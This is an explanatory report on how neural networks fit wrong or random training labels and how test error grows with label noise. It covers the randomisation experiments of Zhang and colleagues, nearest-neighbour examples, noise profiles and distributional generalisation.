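# Training neural networks on wrong labels, and what the resulting test error shows about generalisation

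## What does it mean to generalise from data with wrong labels?

In supervised classification, a branch of machine learning, a program uses labelled examples to learn a rule for labelling new ones. The examples might be photographs labelled with the names of what they show. Much of the research on wrong labels uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. The program learns from 50,000 of these photographs, called the training set, and researchers check the finished rule on the other 10,000, called the test set. A rule generalises if what the program learned from the training set also holds for examples not used in training.

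A neural network is one way of writing such a rule. It is a long formula that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn the numbers in an image into a score for each class. Training usually starts from random parameters and proceeds by gradient descent. The program computes how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss (a measure of error on the training set), shifts all the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats. Networks tend to have far more parameters than training examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network on CIFAR-10 that had about 1.65 million parameters, or 33 for every training image.

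With that much freedom, a rule can match its training labels without capturing anything that holds for other images. This is called overfitting. The closest possible fit is interpolation, where the rule reproduces every training label exactly. Statisticians long treated interpolation as a fault in itself. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) cites a standard book that rejects an estimate as unreasonable because it interpolates the data.

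If a fifth of the training labels are wrong, an interpolating rule has fitted all the wrong ones too. A researcher who corrupted the labels on purpose knows which ones are wrong, and can measure how much fitting them raises the error on new data.

### Errors against true labels and against noisy ones

Test error is the share of new examples that a trained model classifies wrongly, judged by their correct labels. Noisy test error is the same share judged by new labels corrupted by the same process as the training labels. The generalisation gap is the difference between error on new data and error on the training data, when both sets are labelled by the same process. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory* that a small gap makes training error a reliable estimate of error on new data, but does not guarantee a good rule, because both errors may be high.

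Authors use "generalisation error" for different quantities. Zhang and colleagues mean the difference between training and test error. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) plots the test error itself against label corruption and calls it "generalization error". When training error is zero, the two quantities seem to coincide, but only if both sets are scored against the same kind of label. An interpolating model has zero error on its corrupted training labels, so its gap equals its test error on similarly corrupted labels, which can be well above its error on clean labels.

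For two classes the conversion between clean and noisy error is short. Suppose that each label flips to the other class with probability p, independently of everything else. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, introduced this model of noise and worked out how often a rule disagrees with a noisy label. There are two ways for that to happen:

- The rule is wrong and the label did not flip. This has probability test error × (1 − p).
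- The rule is right and the label flipped. This has probability (1 − test error) × p.

Adding them gives

**noisy test error = p + (1 − 2p) × test error.**

A perfect classifier therefore has a noisy test error of p. At p = 0.2, classifiers with test errors of 0.05 and 0.15 have noisy test errors of 0.23 and 0.29, so noise shrinks the difference between them from 0.10 to 0.06 but keeps their order. At p = 0.5, every classifier has a noisy test error of 0.5 and the labels carry no information, which is why Angluin and Laird require p to be below 0.5. As p approaches 0.5, telling a good classifier from a bad one takes more examples.

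The formula relies on label flips being independent of the model's errors, and real labelling mistakes can break that condition. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used datasets and had crowd workers check the flagged examples. They estimate that at least 3.3% of the test labels are wrong on average, with 0.54% in CIFAR-10 and about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. An error rate of 0.54% hardly matters in an experiment that corrupts a fifth of CIFAR-10's labels. However, on the mislabelled examples, larger networks matched the original, mistaken label more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected label less often. When model errors and label errors coincide in this way, the formula overstates the error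 measured against the noisy labels.

### Kinds of wrong label

Experiments most often corrupt labels by uniform replacement. Zhang and colleagues gave each label a fixed probability of being replaced with "a uniform random class". That probability is the corruption rate, and it is higher than the share of labels that end up wrong, because the random class is sometimes the true one. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training labels, a corruption rate of 20% replaces about 10,000. With ten classes, about one in ten of the replacements matches the true class, which leaves about 9,000 wrong labels, or 18%. In general, the wrong share is the corruption rate times (K − 1)/K for K classes, so even a rate of 100% leaves about a tenth of the labels in a ten-class set correct.

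Other researchers draw the replacement from the wrong classes only, so a rate of 20% makes 20% of labels wrong. Both recipes are called symmetric noise. *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) gives separate formulas for flip rates that include the true label and flip rates that exclude it, and a reader comparing error curves from two papers has to check which one applies. The conversion from test error to noisy test error also depends on the recipe. Under uniform replacement at rate p over K classes, a noisy label agrees with the model either because the label was not replaced and the model is right, or because the random draw matched the model's answer. Noisy test error is therefore p(K − 1)/K + (1 − p) × test error, which for ten classes and p = 0.2 is 0.18 + 0.8 × test error.

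Noise can also make a true label more likely to turn into some wrong classes than into others, which the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls asymmetric noise. In the simplest version, pair-flip noise, every corrupted label is changed to the next class on the list.

How much label corruption a method could in principle tolerate depends on how the labels are corrupted, because the true class has to remain the most common label among examples of that class. In a ten-class problem, this holds for uniform replacement at any rate below 100%, for replacement by wrong classes at rates below 90%, and for pair-flip noise at rates below 50%. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) went past the limit by replacing every training label in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a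 wrong one. Their network's test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Labels that are always wrong still carry information, since each rules out one class.

Human mistakes don't exactly follow any of these recipes. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers per image. A single worker's labels were wrong for 17 to 18% of images. Taking a majority vote cut the error rate to 9%, while choosing a wrong label whenever any of the three workers had given one raised it to 40%. One worker therefore produces about as many wrong labels as uniform replacement at a rate of 20%, but the errors are distributed differently. Workers confused trucks and automobiles with each other in roughly 25 to 30% of cases, far more often than they confused any other classes, and mistook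 animals mostly for other animals. The mistakes depended on the individual image as well as its class, which is called instance-dependent noise.

That difference also affects how methods perform. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) presents 90 test settings in which label mistakes arise from controlled corruptions of the data. Two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed in these settings in ways that did not appear when fallible raters produced a similar amount of noise, so the percentage of wrong labels does not fully describe a training set.

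### A worked example: nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour rule is simple enough that the effect of wrong labels can be worked out with arithmetic. It has no parameters to train, and it classifies a new example by copying the label of the closest training example. Leaving aside duplicates, the closest training example to any training example is itself, so the rule interpolates, meaning that it fits every training label exactly.

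Suppose there are two classes, the input fully determines the true class, and each training label is flipped independently with probability p = 0.2. Suppose also that the training set is so large that a new example and its nearest neighbours almost always share a true class. The label copied from the nearest neighbour is then wrong exactly when it was flipped, so test error is 0.20. Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016) prove a more general version in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels*. If R is the lowest test error that any rule could reach, the one-neighbour rule's test error ends up between R + (1 − 2R)p and 2R + (1 − 4R)p as the data grow. When the input fully determines the true class, R is zero and both bounds equal p.

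The conversion formula puts the noisy test error at 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.32. The classical theory of the one-neighbour rule gives the same number. *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014) recounts that the rule's error tends to the average of 2η(1 − η), where η is the probability that the label at a given point is "class one". Here η is 0.8 or 0.2 everywhere, so the error tends to 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The label the rule copies and the new noisy label each have a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong.

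If the three nearest neighbours vote instead, the majority is wrong when two of the three labels are flipped (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096) or all three are (0.2³ = 0.008). Test error therefore falls to 0.104, below the 0.2 error rate of the training labels. However, the rule no longer interpolates, because two neighbours can outvote a training example's own label.

Five voters bring test error down to about 0.058, and more voters reduce it further, but no fixed number brings it to zero. For that, the number of voters must grow with the number of training examples, while becoming an ever smaller fraction of it that tends to zero. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf suggest using about log n voters for n training examples, and Charles Stone proved in 1977 that the error of such a vote tends to the lowest possible. Measured against noisy labels, the lowest possible error is 0.20, which corresponds to a test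 error of 0 on correct labels.

In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) saw both behaviours in a two-class version of MNIST with flipped training labels. As they enlarged the training set, the test error of the growing vote approached zero, while that of the one-neighbour rule levelled off above zero. They call the first behaviour benign, the second tempered, and a method that does no better than chance catastrophic.

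A large vote helps only where the right answer is the most common label nearby. Gao and colleagues show that this condition can fail when the classes overlap and noise flips one class's labels more often than the other's. Suppose 60% of examples at some point belong to class A, and noise turns 30% of A labels into B but leaves B labels alone. Only 42% of the labels there still read A, so a large vote picks B, and more data make that wrong result more likely. Clustered mistakes do similar harm. If the mislabelled 20% were all the pictures of one kind, the neighbours of such a picture would all have wrong labels, and the growing vote would have a test error of 0.20, no better than copying one neighbour.

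Belkin and colleagues prove that, with independent flips, a method can fit every wrong label and still avoid their effect on nearly all new examples, given enough data. They keep the vote among a growing number of neighbours but weight each neighbour by its closeness, with a weight that rises without limit as the distance shrinks to zero. At a training example, that example's own label outweighs all the others, so the rule interpolates. A short distance away, the other neighbours can outvote it. Each wrong label therefore causes errors in a small region around itself, and under suitable smoothness conditions the share of new examples that fall into such regions shrinks to zero as the data grow.

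The table gives the limiting values for all four rules at p = 0.2. The training error counts disagreements with the noisy training labels, and the vote on each training example includes that example's own label.

| Rule | Training error | Test error | Noisy test error | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbour | 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Three neighbours | 0.16 | 0.104 | 0.262 | 0.102 |
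| Growing vote | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Growing vote, weighted to interpolate | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first and last rules both fit every wrong label, but the first has a test error equal to the share of wrong labels, while the last has a test error of zero. They differ in how far the influence of a wrong label reaches. The generalisation gap is a poor guide to this, because the weighted vote has about twice the gap of the three-neighbour vote, yet its test error is zero.

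## What happens when a network is trained on random labels?

A nearest-neighbour rule can fit any labels because it stores the whole training set. A neural network keeps only its parameters, and gradient descent has to find values for them, so training might well fail when the labels follow no pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a variant of the randomisation test from statistics. They trained a network on an image dataset, then trained the same architecture with the same settings on a copy in which random labels replaced the true ones. Nothing in the copy helps to classify a new image. Apart from lucky guesses, a network can fit such labels only by memorising them, which means fitting labels it could not have predicted from the other examples. Their intuition was that training would stall or slow down greatly.

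### The experiments

They prepared six versions of the data:

- **True labels:** the original dataset.
- **Partly corrupted labels:** uniform replacement at a chosen corruption rate.
- **Random labels:** uniform replacement of every label.
- **Shuffled pixels:** one random rearrangement of the pixels, the same for every training and test image.
- **Random pixels:** a different random rearrangement for each image, which leaves little more than its mix of colours.
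- **Gaussian noise:** pixels drawn at random from a bell curve with the mean and variance of the original images.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used three kinds of network. The simplest was the multilayer perceptron, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. The other two were small versions of AlexNet and Inception. These are convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image and so have a built-in bias towards local patterns. The experiments also included a version of Inception without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network during training. The ImageNet experiments used the full-sized Inception V3 and 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes.

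The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, without any of the usual measures against overfitting. Guessing would score 10%.

| Network | Parameters | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Inception, no batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
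| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The small Inception network fitted both the true and the random labels perfectly, but its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and no better than guessing after training on the random ones. The architecture, the number of parameters and the training procedure were the same, so none of these can by itself account for the 85.75%. Training accuracy can't by itself account for it either, because the perceptrons fitted the true labels as well as Inception did and still got about half of the test images wrong.

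On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of the random training labels, and its test accuracy was 0.11%, about what guessing would give (0.1%). The fit was incomplete, but nobody had tuned the settings for random labels. The networks also fitted the training data when the images' pixels were shuffled or randomly generated. When only some of the labels were corrupted, the networks still fitted every training label, but test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels.

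When a network was trained on random labels, the loss barely moved at first, then fell quickly once the network began to fit. The loss began to fall sooner for random pixels and Gaussian noise than for random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because photographs of the same kind of thing resemble each other, which makes it harder for the network to give them unrelated labels.

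They described the extra training time as "a small constant factor", which Jason Hartford, in seminar slides on the paper, estimated from the plot as about three. Attri and Guth (2026) found much the same figure in a rerun ten years later, reported in *Memorization in image classification*. They trained a convolutional network on subsets of CIFAR-10 and counted the passes through the data needed to reach 95% training accuracy. For n training images, the count was close to a + b/n, where b was about 75,000 in every condition and a was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. At 50,000 images, this is about 12 passes for true labels and 36 for random ones.

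By that formula, each random label needs fewer presentations when there are more of them to learn. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, had found the opposite, with noisy data taking more passes to fit as the dataset grew. The networks and stopping points differed, and Attri and Guth ran each configuration only once, so it is unclear which pattern is typical. Both groups did find that network size matters more for noise than for real data. In Attri and Guth's runs, a network had to be roughly a third wider to fit random labels each time the amount of data doubled.

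### What regularisation does and does not do

The usual explanation for why such large networks generalise was regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage overfitting. Weight decay penalises large parameters. Dropout blanks out random parts of a layer's output during training. Data augmentation trains on altered copies of the images, such as cropped or mirrored ones. If only these techniques kept a network from memorising, removing them should ruin its test accuracy on true labels, and keeping them should stop it from fitting random labels.

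Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on true labels with and without regularisation. On CIFAR-10, removing random cropping and weight decay lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy from 89.05% to 85.75%, and AlexNet's from 81.22% to 76.07%. The drop was larger on ImageNet, from 77.84% to 59.80%, though 59.80% is still about 600 times the accuracy of random guessing. Augmentation alone brought accuracy back up to 72.95%. On CIFAR-10, replacing a perceptron with a convolutional network improved accuracy far more than any regulariser did.

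With random labels, the results for weight decay at each network's default strength were:

- The small Inception network and the three-layer perceptron still reached 100% training accuracy.
- The one-layer perceptron reached 99.21%.
- AlexNet failed to converge.

On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 87.81% of the random labels with weight decay, and 91.18% with weight decay and dropout together. Augmentation did not prevent memorisation on CIFAR-10 either. The small Inception network reached 99.93% training accuracy with random cropping and 99.28% with flips and rotations, averaged over the altered images as they came up in training. For these two runs, however, the team had to train for longer and change a decay factor from 0.95 to 0.999 (the appendix calls it weight decay, but 0.95 is the learning-rate decay factor in their other experiments). The claim that nothing had to change therefore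 applies only to the main experiments. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) objects that the early random-label results left out augmentation. That overlooks these two runs, although the team reported only training accuracy for them.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation. The evidence that it is unnecessary is strong, since every network in the table did far better than chance when trained without it. Their evidence that it is insufficient is weaker, because they mostly tested regularisers at default strengths, and even then AlexNet was an exception. Arpit and colleagues varied the strengths, training a separate small AlexNet-style network for each setting of several regularisers, once on CIFAR-10 and once on the same images with random labels. Well-chosen settings, above all of dropout,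 considerably reduced the fit to random labels while leaving accuracy on real data almost unchanged. They describe this as slowing memorisation. So regularisation can limit memorisation, but it does not explain why networks trained without it still generalise.

The remaining possible explanation for generalisation is the training procedure. Stopping early would have raised the unregularised ImageNet network's test accuracy from 59.80% to at most 63.16%, and would not have helped on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues also studied linear models, where they could work out which solution gradient descent finds. Let X be a table with one training example per row, y the labels and w the weights of the model. With more features than examples, many w satisfy Xw = y. Gradient descent changes w only by adding multiples of training examples, so if it starts from w = 0, w always has the form Xᵀα, where α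 lists the multiples. Substituting this gives XXᵀα = y, which has exactly one solution when no example is a linear combination of the others. The resulting w has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) of all the w that satisfy Xw = y.

The same equation works when a similarity score, or kernel, replaces the products in XXᵀ. This method, kernel regression, predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. It interpolated MNIST with a test error of 1.2% and no regularisation. On CIFAR-10 the error was 46%, or 17% when a layer of random, untrained filters processed the images first. A small norm does not fully explain generalisation, because a different preprocessing of MNIST raised the norm from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error.

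### A small network that can fit any labels

The experiments show that training found parameters that fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues also prove that such parameters exist for a much smaller network. Given n distinct points in d dimensions, a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any n labels exactly. The units are ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The network is

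**c(x) = w₁ max(a·x − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ max(a·x − bₙ, 0).**

Here, a is a list of d numbers that all the units share, and a·x is the sum of the products of matching entries in a and x. Each unit also has its own threshold b and output weight w, so the network has d + n + n parameters.

Take three points in the plane, (1, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1), with labels 1, 0 and 1. The proof has three steps.

1. **Put the points on a line.** Choose a so that every point gets a different value of a·x. With a = (1, 0), the first two points would both get 1, so that choice fails. With a = (1, 2), the values are 1, 3 and 5.
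2. **Place one threshold just before each point.** The thresholds 0, 2 and 4 will do. The first point then activates only the first unit, the second point activates two units and the third activates all three.
3. **Solve for the output weights in order.** The three conditions are:
   - w₁ = 1
   - 3w₁ + w₂ = 0
   - 5w₁ + 3w₂ + w₃ = 1

The first condition gives w₁ = 1, the second then gives w₂ = −3 and the third gives w₃ = 5. Each condition adds one new weight with a nonzero coefficient, so a solution exists for any labels. If the third label were 0 instead of 1, w₃ would become 4 and nothing else would change. The same argument works for any n.

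The fitted function does not give sensible predictions at other points. Between the values 1 and 3 it rises to 2 before falling to 0, and it then drops to −2 before rising to 1. These swings come from the choice of thresholds and labels, not from any rule about the data.

Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, so d is 2,352 and the construction needs 102,352 parameters if the ten classes are coded as numbers. The small Inception network has 16 times as many parameters, but the theorem does not cover its architecture.

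Arguments of this kind led some readers to question why the paper drew so much attention. It won a best-paper award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and the conference's own review described it as groundbreaking. Hartford's slides quote that review alongside a comment by the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, who thought the results "completely unsurprising". Dietterich had a point about capacity, since an earlier construction could already fit arbitrary labels, though it used more parameters. But a proof that suitable parameters exist does not imply that gradient descent will find them. Showing that it does, in only three times the usual training time and with settings chosen for a different task, required an experiment.

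Later constructions need far fewer parameters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for N points that are not too close together. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, extend the method to networks of adjustable width and depth. Their network maps the points onto a line, divides them into blocks, and stores the positions and labels of each block as the digits of long binary numbers. Later layers extract the digits until they reach the matching point. Vardi and colleagues prove that a network with so few parameters must have weights with very many digits. The method also requires a limited number of possible labels. For arbitrary real-valued labels, the number of parameters has to grow in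 proportion to N, as it does in the 2n + d construction.

Trained networks seem to store far less information than the bits in their weights could hold. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings, which the models could only memorise. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, and doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. A random choice among ten classes carries about 3.3 bits, so the random labels for CIFAR-10 contain about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit for each parameter of the small Inception network. Image classifiers and language models may differ in how much they can store, but the comparison suggests that memorising the labels used only a small part of the network's capacity.

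### Do networks memorise true labels too?

A network that can memorise 50,000 random labels may need to memorise only a small share of 50,000 true ones. The table allows a rough estimate of that share. The small Inception network classified 85.75% of new images correctly, so if any one image had been left out of training, the network would probably still have predicted its label about 86% of the time. It fitted all the training labels, so it had to memorise the remaining 14% or so, compared with 90% when the labels were random.

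Arpit and colleagues compared how networks fit real and random data. They trained a perceptron for a single pass, from 100 different starting points, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When they replaced the images with noise, error rates varied between examples no more than they would by chance. They also measured how strongly individual training examples affected the loss later in training. Only some of the real examples had a large effect, while nearly all of the random ones did. If the network had been storing real examples one by one, it should have treated them more alike. Arpit and colleagues conclude that networks do not fit real data by brute-force memorisation.

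However, networks trained on true labels retain a lot of information about individual images. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave every ImageNet training image an extra, random label. They trained an image classifier on the true labels and attached a single extra layer to predict the random label from the classifier's internal features. The random labels influenced only this extra layer. By the end of training, it predicted about 70% of them correctly. It failed when the classifier's own parameters were still random, so its later success depended on the classifier's training.

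The 70% measures how easily a simple layer can tell individual training images apart by their features, not the share of true labels that the classifier memorised. A classifier could keep this detail even if it isn't needed to predict the true label. Becker and colleagues also found that suppressing the detail raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet but lowered it on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

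Networks trained on random labels also respond to new images differently from networks trained on true labels. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same random labels from different random starting points. All 20 came to agree on the training images, but on test images they grew more confident and disagreed more with one another as training went on. Networks trained on true labels mostly agreed on the test images. The answers that networks trained on random labels give on new images therefore depend on their starting points. A nearest-neighbour rule with a fixed measure of distance would give the same answers every time, so these networks are not simply copying the label of the closest training image under a shared measure.

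### The 2021 update

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) republished the paper as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, with the same experiments and a clearer explanation of their purpose. The update presents random labels as a test for any measure of generalisation. A measure should be rejected if it has the same value for a network trained on true labels as for one trained on random labels. The update also explains the term "effective capacity", which means the set of rules that a training procedure can reach, rather than all those the network could represent.

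A new section surveys later work, including tighter generalisation bounds, studies of which solutions gradient descent prefers, and evidence that a model can fit every training label, including wrong ones, and still predict well. The authors also compare the situation with the 1960s, when researchers could prove that the perceptron of 1958, a linear classifier trained one example at a time, would generalise if some linear rule labelled all the data correctly. No comparable theorem explained the success of networks with many layers. *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, a commentary published with the update, reaches a similar conclusion about attempts to count a trained network's "effective number of parameters". Several such counts had seemed to track generalisation, but a more extensive study found only a weak correlation.

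## How does test error grow with the share of wrong labels?

When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of randomly assigned training labels in CIFAR-10 from 0 to 100%, their networks fitted every training set, but test error rose steadily to 90%, the error rate of guessing among ten classes. The researchers took this as a sign that the networks pick up whatever signal remains in the labels while fitting the wrong ones by brute force.

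The small Inception network had a test error of about 14% after training on true labels without regularisation. At a corruption rate of 100%, 90% of the labels are wrong and test error is about 90%. Test error therefore rises by about 76 percentage points as the share of wrong labels rises from 0 to 90%, an average of 0.84 points of error per point of wrong labels. These two endpoints don't show how error changes between them, or whether a larger training set would reduce the harm.

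### Noise profiles and the three kinds of overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues introduced the noise profile to separate the lasting harm of wrong labels from the harm that more data would remove. For a given training method and task, the noise profile is the test error approached as the training set grows without limit, as a function of the share p of training labels that are wrong. They estimate it by plotting test error against p for larger and larger training sets and seeing where the curve settles.

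The limit also gives their three kinds of overfitting an exact definition. Let K be the number of classes and R the lowest test error that any rule could reach. As the training set grows, overfitting is

- **benign** if test error tends to R,
- **tempered** if it tends to a value above R but below 1 − 1/K, the error of random guessing,
- **catastrophic** if it tends to 1 − 1/K.

In regression, where the model predicts a number and the error is the average squared difference, catastrophic means that the error grows without limit. A method can be tempered without memorising anything, because the error of a rule too simple for its task also settles above R. But such a rule makes errors even when all the labels are right, so the whole profile is more informative than the category.

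Their main experiments used a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections around its layers, trained until it fit every training label. For the two-class task, they sorted eight of the CIFAR-10 classes into animals and vehicles and flipped up to half the labels. For the ten-class task, they replaced up to 90% of the labels with ones drawn only from the wrong classes. In both tasks, test error rose with the share of wrong labels, and as the training set grew, the error curves converged to one well above zero, a pattern called tempered overfitting.

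An even simpler task gave the same result. They drew points at random from a sphere, gave every point the same true label, and flipped some of the training labels. A rule that ignored its input and always gave the more common label would match every true label. But perceptrons with three hidden layers, trained on up to 360,000 points until they fit every training label, failed to learn this constant rule even when only a few labels were wrong. So the difficulty of recognising photographs can't be why the harm persists.

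The classification profiles also had a common shape. They all seemed to approach straight lines with a slope of one, so that each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered test accuracy by about one percentage point.

### Why a slope of one is not obvious

With two classes and half of the labels flipped, the labels carry no information, so test error must be 50%. If test error is zero on clean labels, the profile must rise from 0 at p = 0 to 0.5 at p = 0.5, which gives an average slope of one whatever the method. The same holds with ten classes, where test error must reach 90% when 90% of the labels are wrong. These endpoints don't explain why the profile is a straight line between them.

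The profiles of the nearest-neighbour rules from the start of this report have the same endpoints but curve differently between them. The table gives their test errors for two classes and a very large training set, along with those of a catastrophic method.

| Share of wrong labels | Growing vote (benign) | Three neighbours (tempered) | One neighbour (tempered) | Catastrophic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
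| 0.1 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.216 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.352 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a method copies a single training label for each prediction, its test error rises with the share of wrong labels along a straight line of slope one. Any averaging over neighbouring examples brings the error below this line, because correct labels can easily outvote a few wrong ones. The error rises above the line if wrong labels affect more than their share of the surrounding space. A slope of one is odd for a neural network, which has no explicit rule for copying training labels. In kernel regression, the error is also proportional to the noise, but usually with a constant below one.

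### Networks that repeat the noise

The best description of this behaviour is in *Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020), which came two years before the noise profiles. Nakkiran and Bansal sorted the ten CIFAR-10 classes into animals and objects, then relabelled 30% of the cats as objects, so only 3% of all the labels were wrong. They trained a Wide ResNet to interpolation on these two labels, which did not identify which animals were cats.

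The network classified roughly 30% of the cats in the test set as objects, while its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected. Its errors therefore matched the label noise in both the class affected and the share of wrong labels, although the network could have ignored so little noise or spread its errors over all the animals.

In a second experiment they kept the ten classes and gave a share p of one class the label of another. The best possible classifier would give that class its correct label while p was below 0.5 and the other label once p was above 0.5. The trained network instead gave the other label to about a share p of the class's test examples, for every p. They also tried a pattern in which each class kept half its labels and lost 20% to one class and 30% to another, and the network's test predictions confused the classes in nearly the same proportions. Other kinds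 of model also repeated the noise in their training labels, including decision trees that classified DNA sequences and a kernel method on MNIST.

Nakkiran and Bansal turned these results into a conjecture about interpolating models that applies to any way of sorting the inputs into groups, such as cats, dogs and ships. They conjecture that a model trained on any other labels for the same inputs will give each label to each group about as often as the training labels do, if the same kind of model, trained on the same number of examples labelled with the groups, would put new examples in the right group with probability at least 1 − ε. Under the conjecture, the joint distribution of group and prediction differs from the joint distribution of group and training label by at most ε in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions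 assign to the same event.

The conjecture implies a slope of one when the groups are the true classes. A share p of the training labels are wrong, so by the conjecture, the share of wrong predictions on new examples, which is the test error, is within ε of p. If the network could learn the true classes almost perfectly from clean labels, ε is close to zero and test error is close to p.

When ε is larger, the conjecture allows a wide band of test errors, and a more specific assumption is needed to get a line. Suppose that the network first puts an image in a class, with error rate e, and then answers as if it drew one of the noisy labels of that class at random. With ten classes and wrong labels spread evenly over the other nine, there are two ways for the answer to be right:

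- The class is right and the drawn label is correct. This has probability (1 − e)(1 − p).
- The class is wrong, but the drawn label is a wrong one that happens to name the true class. This has probability e × p/9.

Subtracting both from one gives

**test error = e + (1 − 10e/9) × p.**

The slope is one when e = 0. For the small Inception network, e is about 0.14 and the slope is 0.84, which agrees with the two ends of its curve. This agreement doesn't test the assumption, because any network that falls to chance on random labels would have the same ends.

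Baygorrea and Gomes measured points in between by training a perceptron with two hidden layers on the 60,000 training images of MNIST for 200 passes. They drew replacement labels only from the wrong classes and averaged over ten runs at each noise level. The table compares their test errors with the formula's values, where e is 1.5%, their error on clean labels.

| Wrong training labels (%) | Measured test error (%) | Test error from the formula (%) | Wrong labels the network had fitted (%) |
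|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | – |
| 20 | 14.5 | 21.2 | 97.9 |
| 40 | 34.1 | 40.8 | 98.0 |
| 60 | 57.0 | 60.5 | 97.4 |
| 80 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 96.2 |
| 100 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 96.2 |

At high noise the formula is almost exact. At 20% it overstates the harm by about half, so some of the noise this network had fitted did not raise its test error. The network left too few wrong labels unfitted to account for the gap. In further runs with a different optimiser the networks did interpolate, and wrong labels reduced their accuracy by about as much. Perhaps 60,000 images are too few for the profile to have settled, or perceptrons average over neighbouring examples a little more than the Wide ResNets do. The study is recent, but its network has only 669,706 parameters, so it adds evidence at more noise levels but not at larger scale. Mallinar and colleagues had already noted that their own measurements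 lacked larger models and datasets.

The conjecture also has known exceptions. Nakkiran and Bansal found that a perceptron did not reproduce the result of the cat experiment. A perceptron cannot tell cats from dogs well even with correct labels, so cats are not a group it could learn, and the conjecture does not cover them. A ResNet stopped before it had fitted the mislabelled cats also did not reproduce the label noise in its test predictions.

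It is less clear whether a network must fit every training label to behave this way. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) described similar behaviour in a 110-layer ResNet trained on half of a noisy CIFAR-10 and tested on the other half. Its accuracy against the noisy test labels was a quadratic function of p, the share of wrong labels. A network that repeated the noise in its training labels would produce this result, because its prediction would match a noisy test label when both were correct, with probability (1 − p)², or when both gave the same wrong class, with probability p²/9. However, the ResNet trained on randomly altered copies of the images, and at high noise its training accuracy stayed very low.

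### Has anyone explained the slope?

The conjecture describes how interpolating networks behave but doesn't explain why. Nakkiran and Bansal proved it for the one-neighbour rule under mild assumptions, without needing an enormous training set. Their intuition is that networks are "local" in a similar sense, meaning that the prediction for a new image depends mostly on training images that the network represents similarly. In 2022, Mallinar and colleagues still described the slope as an open theoretical question.

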